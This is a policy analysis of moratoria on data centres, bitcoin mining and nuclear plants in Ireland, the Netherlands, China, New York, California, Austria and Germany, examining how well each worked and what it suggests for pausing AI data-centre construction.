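| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
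| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

Ireland's data centres used almost twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2021, and they accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in national consumption over those years. The Central Statistics Office finds data centres by searching for operators' names and examining heavy users, so it may miss some small ones, but including them would not change the trend.

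The growth came from contracts that companies had signed before the rules. EirGrid and SONI, the grid operator in Northern Ireland, count about 2,400 megavolt-amperes (MVA, close to megawatts) under contract to 22 data-centre projects and a few other large technology sites. A company usually signs for far more power than it needs at first and fills its buildings over several years. Data centres drew about 875 MW on average in 2025, little more than a third of the contracted amount. Almost all the unused capacity is around Dublin and was contracted before November 2021.

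According to the regulator, the CRU, EirGrid forecasts from existing contracts alone that data centres will use 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, or 31% of Ireland's electricity demand. That may be too high. The same forecast put 2025 use at 9.4 terawatt-hours, while the CSO measured 7.7, although differences in what each body counts could explain part of the gap. Growth in data centres' electricity use has also slowed, from 31% in 2022 to about 10% a year in 2024 and 2025. The rules probably contributed by keeping new sites out, but existing contracts still have so much unused capacity that companies must also be taking it up more slowly.

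Before EirGrid stopped accepting new data centres in Dublin, it had issued seven amber alerts about the electricity supply within 12 months, and it expects Ireland to miss its reliability standard from 2026 to 2028. The grid would therefore have stopped or delayed many projects in Dublin under any policy. Elsewhere in Ireland the network had more capacity, but almost no companies won contracts there either. That may be because of the requirement to bring generators, or because companies did not want to build far from Dublin.

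A large data centre can't secretly break a rule about grid connections, but it can try to operate without the grid. Some companies in Ireland looked at running on their own gas plants, according to DatacenterDynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible*. But Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned pipeline company, stopped signing new connections while the regulator reviewed its policy, which left 15 data centres in the queue, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025).

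In December 2025 the regulator replaced the criteria with firm conditions. A new data centre of 10 MVA or more must now pay for or build generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the full capacity of its grid connection. Within six years it must also cover at least 80% of its annual use with new renewable power from Ireland. EirGrid published the application process on 20 May 2026. The new policy is stricter for Dublin, because EirGrid now rejects applications for constrained locations on receipt, whereas a constrained location used to count against an application. Existing data centres keep their terms unless they ask for more power.

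The route is formally open, but backlogs in planning and grid connections make new capacity unlikely before 2027, according to DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026). DC Byte also doubts that the gas network can supply many new plants. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth have challenged the policy in the High Court, partly because it lets data centres take 20% of their power from non-renewable sources. The hearing is in May 2027.

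### The Netherlands

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer froze new data centres for a year. They used a preparatory decision, a Dutch planning measure that keeps land use unchanged while a council writes new rules. Marieke van Doorninck, the Amsterdam alderman for planning, said that municipalities had "hardly any instruments" to control where data centres went, according to Global Construction Review's *Amsterdam declares halt datacentre construction*. Haarlemmermeer was also worried about electricity, because data centres used about 18% of the municipality's power and parts of its grid were full (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020).

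The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, put the Amsterdam region's capacity at 771 MW, up nearly 20% in a year, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amsterdam pauses data center building*. Projects already under way continued, the association told its members in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019).

When building resumed, Amsterdam allowed 67 MVA of new connections a year. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that nearly all of that until 2025 would go to Equinix and Global Switch, which already had sites in the city and had agreed their expansions with it. Haarlemmermeer also resumed issuing permits. The municipality's running tally, *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025), includes two from 2022, for 45 MW and 80 MW. The 2019 freeze therefore held back newcomers much more than established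 operators.

The grid would have held back new data centres anyway. Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) found that most of the Amsterdam region had very little electricity to spare for them, and that expanding the network would require heavy investment and take a long time. Since April 2024, national rules have also put housing ahead of commercial data centres in the queue for grid capacity.

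In November 2023 Amsterdam froze data centres again and announced a much stricter "no, unless" policy, set out in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023). Existing projects could go ahead up to a total of 350 MVA, and anything beyond that would have to serve a demonstrable interest of the city. The earlier limit of 67 MVA a year would have allowed 670 MVA over a decade, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market* gives the same figure for the expansion that the draft plan would block. If the 350 MVA comes out of that total, the change removed about 320 MVA of permitted growth. This is the closest figure from Amsterdam to a measure of what the city stopped, though companies might never have built all of it.

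In April 2025 the city's executive went further and said it wanted no new data centres or expansions until the end of 2035. Only projects that had applied before 28 December 2023, or were already in advanced talks, could continue, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The council adopted the zoning plan that June.

The Dutch national government separately banned new hyperscale data centres, the largest type, across the country for nine months from 16 February 2022. It renewed the ban twice before a permanent rule took effect on 1 January 2024. The rule, published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2023), covers data centres with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a connection of 70 MW or more. It exempts a few sites in two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon. According to a government memo, sites that already existed, had permits or had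 applied before the first ban kept their rights.

The ban applies only to projects that exceed both limits, 70 MW and 10 hectares. A three-tower data centre planned for Amsterdam's port area, all of it for Microsoft's use, has a 99 MW connection. The housing minister told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the ban would not have covered it because its floor area is under 10 hectares. The developer had also applied early, in December 2019, during Amsterdam's first freeze, and received its building permit in November 2020. In April 2026 it had not yet built the towers, and an appeal against the environmental permits was pending. AI is likely to widen this gap in the rule, because AI racks draw much more power in the same floor space, so a developer could fit far more than 70 MW into less than 10 hectares.

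The exempt areas are also attracting projects. A Google subsidiary has bought 50 hectares in Hollands Kroon for a new hyperscale data centre, according to Commissie mer, which advises Dutch authorities on environmental assessments. The national rule thus limits where the largest data centres can be built but doesn't ban them nationwide.

### Whether the projects went abroad

Johor is the clearest case of data centres crossing a border. In the Netherlands, the Google project shows that a company can still build within the country, on a site the government has chosen. Ireland had no cheap neighbour like Johor and no exempt province, and data-centre companies there mostly waited. EirGrid warned the government that data centres might leave in a "mass exodus", but at the end of 2025 the industry was still asking for about 5.8 GW beyond what it had under contract. That is close to the whole country's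 peak demand, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply close to Ireland's peak* (2025). As in New York, such requests overstate what companies would build, but companies that had given up on Ireland would not have made them. Some may also have built elsewhere while keeping their place in the queue.

Ireland's old contracts also made waiting easier, because companies with spare capacity in their Dublin grid connections could keep adding computers without new approval. Singapore's pause hurt newcomers more, and a site in Johor was close enough to serve many of the same customers.

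### Better terms or lost investment

All three countries set stricter conditions after their pauses. Singapore provides the best evidence that a pause improves a government's bargaining position, because companies there competed on energy efficiency and on the other investments they would make. Officials had this leverage because capacity was scarce, and they might have had less if they had offered 1,000 MW instead of 80 MW.

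Ireland's terms are stricter still. Before 2021, EirGrid did not require data centres to provide generators or renewable power. But the new conditions don't apply to the 2,400 MVA already under contract, which will account for most of the growth for years, and the regulator took four years to write them.

Amsterdam's first attempt produced much less. While the city was preparing its policy, an official told Computer Weekly that the city would rather talk to the industry about what was workable than impose rules. The trade body, the Dutch Data Center Association, welcomed the outcome as "another 10 years of sustainable growth" in *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020). Three years later the city froze construction again.

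The industry and its allies in government say that pauses drive away investment. The Dutch trade body said that data centres brought in 20% of the country's foreign direct investment, and Ireland's enterprise department and its inward investment agency told EirGrid that data centres drew other employers to the country. Neither claim shows how much investment the pauses deterred. Edgar van Essen, who runs Switch Datacenters in Amsterdam, says in DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* that investors thought the 2019 freeze, which covered only part of the region, had closed the whole area. If he is right, the freeze deterred projects that it did not forbid, and these would not appear in any list of refused permits.

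Established operators benefited from the first Amsterdam pause, but the later rules limit their expansion too. Equinix, Global Switch and Switch objected to the new zoning plan, and the city (Gemeente Amsterdam) replied in its *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025).

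## China's ban on bitcoin mining

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands restricted new data centres but let existing ones stay open. In 2021 China outlawed bitcoin mining and shut down machines that were already running. In bitcoin mining, specialised machines compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds it first earns new bitcoins. More guesses mean a better chance of winning, so miners run warehouses full of machines day and night. In December 2025 miners worldwide were using electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is about 25 times what Ireland's data centres used in 2025.

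### What China ordered

Some Chinese local governments, especially in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, had attracted bitcoin miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading because of the financial risks. Inner Mongolia sped up closing its mines to meet its energy targets, and officials in parts of Sichuan told miners to remove their machines.

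China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued detailed national rules with ten other bodies in September, after most of the machines had stopped. The rules banned new mines, told power companies not to supply miners, and made blocking new mines part of how Beijing judges local governments on energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Existing mines had to close on a timetable. The rules also put mining on the list of industries "to be eliminated", which cut it off from investment and bank credit.

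Officials put financial pressure on miners as well as cutting their power. Fortune (2021) reported that the planning agency asked local governments to investigate unusual electricity use, call in loans and end tax breaks. It also added a surcharge of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to miners' electricity price while they closed down. Businesses in Sichuan and Inner Mongolia normally pay 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. Inner Mongolia raised the surcharge to 1 yuan and Sichuan raised it to 2, so miners in Sichuan paid about four times as much for power as other firms.

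Chinese courts stopped enforcing mining contracts. In one case, a company sought 5.3 million yuan for mining income it had lost in power failures. The judges declared its contract void and awarded nothing, and the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for other judges. In another case, a buyer of three faulty mining machines got the purchase price back, but only because the judges treated the sale as void. A miner whose supplier cheats can recover at most the money already paid, so every deal carries more risk.

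The Communist Party's disciplinary body also accused Xiao Yi, a former provincial official in Jiangxi, of taking bribes and using his position to support mining companies, according to Bloomberg (2021). Bloomberg also reported that miners were posing as data researchers and storage firms to stay in business. The September rules told inspectors to search technology parks for hidden mines but to leave ordinary cloud computing alone. In 2022 Shanghai told data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke it faced higher power prices and penalties under the city's credit system, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022). So even in China, officials relied partly on companies to report how they used their computers.

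The rules did not make mining a crime for individuals. Small miners risked losing their machines and contracts, but they did not risk prison unless they broke another law.

### How much mining stopped

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of world bitcoin mining from September 2019 to January 2022. Michel Rauchs, who worked there, reported the earlier figures in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) and *Geographic shift* (2021), and the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) added the last few months.

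| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share was already falling before the ban, so other countries would have gained some ground without it.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its figures from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. Each pool uses its members' internet addresses to estimate where they are and sends the centre a total for each country. The pools that took part held 32% to 38% of world mining, and the centre assumes that the rest was spread in the same way, according to its *Methodology*. That assumption may be wrong because most of these pools used to have their headquarters in China. Miners can also connect through a server in another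 country, which makes them appear to be there.

China's recorded share of zero for July and August 2021 is almost certainly too low. In September it jumped to 22.3%, and nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The centre thinks it more likely that many miners kept working through the summer and disguised their locations, then took less care to hide once they felt safer. Its figures for Ireland and Germany support this. Together the two countries appeared to have 9% of world mining in August 2021, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either. By January, when Chinese miners were showing up in the data again, that had fallen to 5%.

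The network's total computing power is a better check, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Rauchs reported that it fell by 38% in June 2021. That is close to China's share before the ban, so most Chinese machines stopped, even if some never did. Fortune reported that it fell by more than half from its mid-May peak to early July.

The network's computing power reached its lowest point on 27 June, at about 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 21 December it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. China had shut down the largest mining industry in the world, and the world total took about six months to recover. The ban probably set mining back by somewhat more than that, since mining would have kept growing without it.

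### Where the machines went

The initial rise in the American share overstates how many machines moved there. If China's 46% had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the US share would still have risen from 16.8% to 31%. Computing power is a better guide, and in the US it grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Some of the added machines came from China and others were new, but the centre's figures do not separate them. Georgia had the most, with 31% of US mining, followed by Texas and Kentucky. All three offered some mix of cheap power, space to rent and friendly laws.

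Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap energy, and its mining peaked in October 2021. Then the country ran short of electricity. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop, and the government raised taxes on them and began closing unregistered mines. By 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). A country that takes in a displaced industry may soon have the same reasons to restrict it.

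China banned bitcoin mining partly to cut carbon emissions, but research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that the ban made mining worse for the environment. One likely reason is that miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower, which they had used heavily in the rainy season. A ban that moves noise or water use out of a town helps that town, but carbon does the same damage wherever miners emit it. Banning data centres out of fear of advanced AI presents the same difficulty, because a dangerous model would be no safer if it were trained abroad.

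### Mining returns to China

Nobody has continued the Cambridge series for China. The centre's 2025 survey of miners had no data on the country, according to CoinGeek. Later estimates come from companies in the bitcoin industry, and their methods differ, so a difference between their figures and the centre's may not reflect a real change. Luxor, a mining-services company, put China's share of global mining at 14% in October 2025, the third largest in the world. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

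Reuters found several reasons for mining's return. Bitcoin prices had reached a record. Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and some local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that new projects were under construction and that "people mine where electricity is cheap". Equipment was also easy to get because China had not banned making or selling mining machines. Canaan, the second-largest maker, earned 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 3% in 2022. A person with knowledge of the figures told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Uncertainty over US tariffs also disrupted Canaan's American sales that year.

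In February 2026 eight government departments restated the ban and ordered remaining mines to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The notice also forbids manufacturers from selling mining machines within China, ChainCatcher reports. Luxor estimates that China's hashrate fell from about 145 exahashes per second in late 2025 to about 115 in mid-2026, a drop of a fifth, while the world total fell by about a tenth. Philpot, who works for Luxor, attributes China's decline over the past year to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. Low bitcoin prices were pushing miners out of business almost everywhere, so enforcement probably explains only part of the decline.

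The world's miners used about 20 megawatts for each exahash per second at the end of 2025. At that rate, China's illegal mines still draw more than 2 gigawatts, twice as much as Amazon's campus in Indiana. Their share of world mining is about a quarter of China's share in April 2021, but the network has grown so much that they probably make more guesses per second than the legal industry did then. Some are well hidden. Others seem to survive because local officials have spare power to sell and little reason to look, much as the city of Umatilla has little reason to welcome Oregon's pause.

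Venezuela restated its ban on mining in May 2026, yet mining there grew by about 20% in the latest quarter. Philpot reports that most of this mining belongs to the state, and that the police act against private miners who draw on the household grid. A government that bans AI data centres might likewise exempt its own.

### New York's two-year limit

New York's restriction was much narrower than China's. In November 2022 Governor Hochul signed a law that barred the state's environmental agency for two years from issuing permits to fossil-fuel power plants that would supply bitcoin mines on the same site. The law also required the agency to study the industry's environmental effects. Hochul took the same approach to data centres in 2026, withholding state permits pending a study.

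The law came after a company called Greenidge reopened an old power plant on Seneca Lake and used it to mine bitcoin, and residents feared that other disused plants would follow. For two years, no such plant could get a new permit, but the law did not cover miners who bought their power from the grid or applications already filed. Greenidge had applied to renew its permit before the law passed, and although the state refused the renewal on other grounds, the plant kept running while the company appealed. The law lapsed in November 2024.

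According to the Cambridge centre's figures, New York had about 10% of US mining at the end of 2021, and miners could operate in many other states. The law may have kept a few old plants shut, but it was too narrow to affect the amount of mining in the country.

### Mining machines and AI chips

Bitcoin mining was about as easy to move as any industry can be. Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season's cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% in a single season, according to Rauchs. A company could also ship a few thousand AI chips abroad without much trouble, but it would have to build the heavy power equipment and liquid cooling again at the new site.

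Mining machines also work independently. Each makes its own guesses, so a thousand of them in a thousand sheds earn about as much as a thousand in one building. Chinese miners hid by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the grid. Scattering training chips this way would greatly slow the training, so a ban on training in large data centres would be harder to evade than China's ban on mining. Inference, the running of trained models, is closer to mining because a single rack can answer requests on its own. A government that banned it could expect the kind of evasion that China has seen.

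A large AI cluster also needs more skilled labour than a bitcoin mine. A few technicians can look after thousands of mining machines, since each needs little more than power, a fan and an internet connection. The cluster needs engineers who can install its cooling and networks, find faults and restart a training run when chips fail. Those engineers are scarce and can't easily hide where they work.

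AI companies would have more reason to move than miners did, however. Fred Thiel, who runs the mining company MARA, says that AI data centres cost significantly more to set up than mines but earn far more per megawatt, according to CoinGeek's *Poolin bankrupt, Core Scientific pays $42M to end Proto deal*. Displaced AI data centres would probably take longer to reappear than the six months that mining took, because of the higher building costs, but companies would probably try hard to rebuild them for the revenue.

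Losing computing power also matters more in AI than in bitcoin mining. The bitcoin software makes the puzzles easier when miners leave, so the supply of new coins soon returns to normal and each remaining miner earns more. AI has no such adjustment. If a ban removed a third of the chips available for training and experiments, developers would have to run fewer experiments or train smaller models until they replaced the chips. Even a partial or temporary ban could therefore slow AI more than China's ban slowed bitcoin.

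China did not ban domestic sales of mining machines until 2026, after miners had been restocking for years. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a government that wanted to limit AI could start with those companies.

Bitcoin mining and AI now compete for the same sites. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, Philpot reports, and some are converting mines that already have land and a grid connection. A law that bans only the construction of new data centres could miss these conversions.

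## Laws against new nuclear power plants

California has had a moratorium on building new nuclear plants since 1976, and no company has broken the law. Nobody can hide a nuclear plant, so the state has never had to search for illegal ones, as China does for bitcoin mines. California's law is also the closest legal precedent for the moratorium in the federal data-centre bill, which would likewise end when a condition is met.

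### California's condition

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. In the mid-1970s American utilities kept it in pools of water beside their reactors, and the federal government had no permanent site for it. Campaigners put Proposition 15 on California's June 1976 ballot. It would have barred new plants until the state was satisfied that a disposal method was safe. The legislature passed a milder law as an alternative, and voters rejected the proposition.

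*Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019) bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible US agency has approved it. The commission must then report to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. If the commission repeats a rejected finding, only a new statute can block it. A companion section also requires federal approval of a technology for reprocessing spent fuel.

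The law exempted four reactors already planned or under construction, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. All four opened in the 1980s, so California's nuclear output rose for a decade after the freeze began.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the law requires an approved and demonstrated disposal method, not a working disposal site. The California Energy Commission decided in January 1978 that no such method existed. It refused three utilities' request to reconsider, but it called the finding advisory and expected significant developments soon, according to a federal official's report, Ryan's *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition* (1978). Neither the state commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has yet found that such a method exists, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications'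 *AB 2647* (2026).

Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site in 1987, and federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Nevada fought the project, and Congress withdrew the funding in 2011. The United States had about 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel in 1983 and now has about 95,000, more than the 70,000 that Yucca Mountain could legally hold, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository in October 2026. That may help show that the technology works, but California's law still requires approval by a US agency.

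California therefore made the end of its freeze depend on the federal government and, in practice, on Nevada. Californians who oppose nuclear power have no reason to help either succeed.

A bill to repeal California's law against new nuclear plants died in committee in 2008, and later bills to exempt small reactors also failed (Washington Examiner, *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*). In 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon proposed to exempt reactor designs that the NRC had licensed. Legislators reduced the bill to a requirement for a study before its first hearing (Davis Vanguard, *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647*, 2026). The reduced bill became law on 30 September, and the Energy Commission must finish the study by January 2028 (CalMatters, *AB 2647*, 2026).

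Calderon complained that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 clean electricity plans because the moratorium forbade them. If she is right, the moratorium also deprived legislators of the estimates they would need to decide whether to lift it.

California's freeze on new nuclear plants has no end date, so its supporters only have to stop a repeal to keep it. A freeze with an end date has to be renewed, and New York's limit on bitcoin mining lapsed after two years because legislators did not renew it.

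### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Two California utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal law overrode the freeze. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the freeze in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources* (1983).

Justice Byron White's opinion is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, only the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it, where it should go and what customers should pay. A state that banned reactors because it thought them unsafe would be regulating radiation safety, so its ban would be void.

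So the case depended on why California had acted. The state argued that its concern was money. Without a disposal site, storage pools would fill up and reactors might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for plants that produced nothing. White accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and California could have stopped every new plant anyway by refusing permits one at a time on economic grounds.

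The utilities also pointed out that the NRC was still licensing reactors despite the waste problem. White answered that an NRC licence allows a company to build a plant but does not require it to, so a utility could obey both federal and state law by not building. He wrote that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power but had left states enough authority for its development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons", and that Congress could change the law if it disliked the result. The Senate had voted in 1982 to declare conditions like California's satisfied, but the House removed the clause.

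Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have gone further and let a state refuse nuclear plants for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. The law professor Tarlock (1983) agreed with the outcome but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law overrides state law.

Some later courts have looked more closely at lawmakers' motives. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee plant, because the legislative record showed that lawmakers were worried about radiation.

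Congress has passed no comparable law reserving AI safety to the federal government, so this ruling does not limit a state's reasons for pausing data centres. If Congress did pass one, a pause justified by electricity bills would be safer in court than one justified by fear of AI. Remarks like those of the New York senator who called AI uncontrollable could then be used as evidence against the state's law.

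### Which states froze nuclear power, and which have stopped

Sixteen states have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Rhode Island acted in 1974, two years before California. Several later states tied their restrictions to nuclear waste, while others left the decision to voters or legislators. Eight laws remain fully in force, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

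| State | What a new plant needs |
|---|---|
| California | Federally approved means of waste disposal and reprocessing |
| Hawaii | Two-thirds of both legislative houses |
| Maine | A statewide vote, and a permanent waste site working by the time the plant is complete |
| Massachusetts | A statewide vote, then legislators' certification of a waste disposal route and other plans |
| Minnesota | Repeal of the ban |
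| Oregon | A federal waste repository and a statewide vote |
| Rhode Island | Legislative approval |
| Vermont | Legislative approval |

The trade body describes Minnesota's ban as tied to waste disposal, but the Energy Department calls it an outright ban on construction.

Two other states keep partial limits. Connecticut has allowed new reactors at its existing plant since 2022, and since 2025 it has also allowed them elsewhere if local voters agree. New York's ban covers only Long Island and part of Queens.

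Six states have repealed their laws: Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), Illinois and New Jersey (both 2026). New Jersey had required a permanent federal waste site before it would issue permits, a rule Governor Mikie Sherrill called "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*. In half a century, no state has ended a freeze because its waste condition was met.

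### Austria's vote and Germany's phase-out

Austria banned nuclear power after it had finished building a plant. On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start the reactor of about 700 MW at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against the reactor. Parliament outlawed nuclear power that December and wrote the ban into constitutional law in 1999.

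The vote stopped the only nuclear plant Austria had built, and the ban has lasted 48 years. Utilities built a coal plant at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf, and ran it on coal until 2019. Austria had good substitutes, since its rivers supply most of its electricity and it can import the rest, partly from reactors in neighbouring countries.

Germany had 19 working reactors when it passed its first phase-out law in 2002. The law forbade new commercial plants and gave each existing reactor a fixed amount of electricity still to produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the same government dropped the extension and closed the eight oldest or most troubled reactors, and a new law set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022. Russia's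 invasion of Ukraine then cut gas supplies, so the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

Germany's phase-out took 21 years and changed course three times, but it ended nuclear power generation, which had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity in 2000. The changes were also expensive. The power companies sued over the 2011 law, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

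Between 2010 and 2023, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by more than 130 terawatt-hours, while its annual output from wind, solar and other renewables rose by about 165. Coal generation roughly halved, partly because Germany used less electricity, and the country went from exporting power to importing it. Germany's carbon emissions fell, but the phase-out probably made them fall less, because the new wind and solar farms could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running.

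### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years after 1978, but the timing does not suggest that the state freezes were the cause. The figures below are approximate, since published counts differ by a reactor or two in some years.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
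| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |

Orders for new reactors fell by about 90% between 1973 and 1975, before California passed its law against new plants. Only Rhode Island, a tiny state, had passed one by then. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, including those in states without such laws.

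Slower growth in electricity demand explains most of the collapse in orders. American use grew by about 7% a year until 1973, stalled in 1974 after the oil shock, and then grew by roughly 3% a year for the rest of the decade. A new reactor took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, according to evidence in the Supreme Court case, so utilities had to base their orders on the demand they expected more than a decade later. Over 12 years, demand rises by 125% at 7% a year but by 43% at 3%, so a utility needs only about a third as much new capacity at the lower rate.

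New reactor orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, so the accident does not explain their absence. It did more harm to reactors already under construction. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered costly changes, and utilities cancelled about 60 more reactors in the 1980s. High interest rates made the delays more expensive.

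The effect of cost is harder to separate from that of law. Reactors that opened in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those of the early 1970s, even after inflation, and federal safety rules caused some of the increase. Heninger's argument that regulation made nuclear power uneconomic is about these rules, not the state freezes. Utilities also managed large projects badly and kept changing their designs, so regulation cannot explain the whole increase.

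Even states without these laws have gained few new reactors. In the whole country, companies have finished only two power reactors that they began after the 1970s. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which had no ban, and they cost more than $30 billion. Repeal has made little difference so far. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia lifted their bans between 2016 and 2022, and none had a new power reactor by the end of 2026. Kentucky's legislature passed no other nuclear laws for several years after its repeal, according to GAIN's *State Nuclear Policies* (2025), a summary from a national laboratory.

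California's freeze on new nuclear plants did stop one, Sundesert, which San Diego's utility wanted to build in the desert near Arizona. The utility gave up in 1978 after the legislature refused to exempt the plant. A federal trial court found that the freeze made further investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the utilities would revive their plans if the law were struck down. The utilities had an interest in claiming this, and they also told the Supreme Court that they would not build unless most of California's other licensing rules were struck down too. Local voters could also block a plant without the state's help, as Kern County's did in 1978, when they rejected one by 70% to 30%.

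California also got nuclear power from outside the state. Its utilities own more than a quarter of Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona that opened in the 1980s. The Supreme Court had noted that California's law did not forbid its utilities to build plants in other states.

After 1980 the freeze probably blocked little that anyone wanted to build. Ralph Cavanagh, a lawyer who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says that no Californian power company "has had the slightest interest" in more plants at that cost, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Cavanagh has long worked for an environmental group, so he is not neutral. Southern California's association of public utilities said in 2026 that the law limits its members' ability to develop advanced reactors, but it did not name a plant that anyone would have started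 without the law.

The nuclear freezes are a limited precedent for slowing AI. They lasted partly because few companies still wanted to build nuclear plants, and because coal and gas plants could supply the same electricity. Companies now want to build AI data centres faster than utilities can connect them, and a firm that needs to train a larger model has no close substitute for more computing. A freeze on data centres would stop far more construction than the nuclear laws did, and it would face much stronger pressure for repeal.

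### Building in other countries

While American orders disappeared, other countries kept building. France decided in 1974 to replace oil with nuclear power, and within about 25 years it had more than 50 reactors supplying roughly three-quarters of its electricity. World nuclear capacity rose from about 130 GW in 1980 to about 320 GW in 1990. Growth then nearly stopped. Capacity was roughly 380 GW in 2025, and nuclear power's share of world electricity had fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%.

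China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991. By the end of 2025 it had nearly 60 and was building about 30 more, roughly half of all reactors under construction in the world. The United States still has more in operation, with 94 in March 2026. China also paused its approvals after Fukushima but resumed them in 2012. It builds reactors in about six years, at a small fraction of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, partly because it repeatedly orders similar plants from a few state companies.

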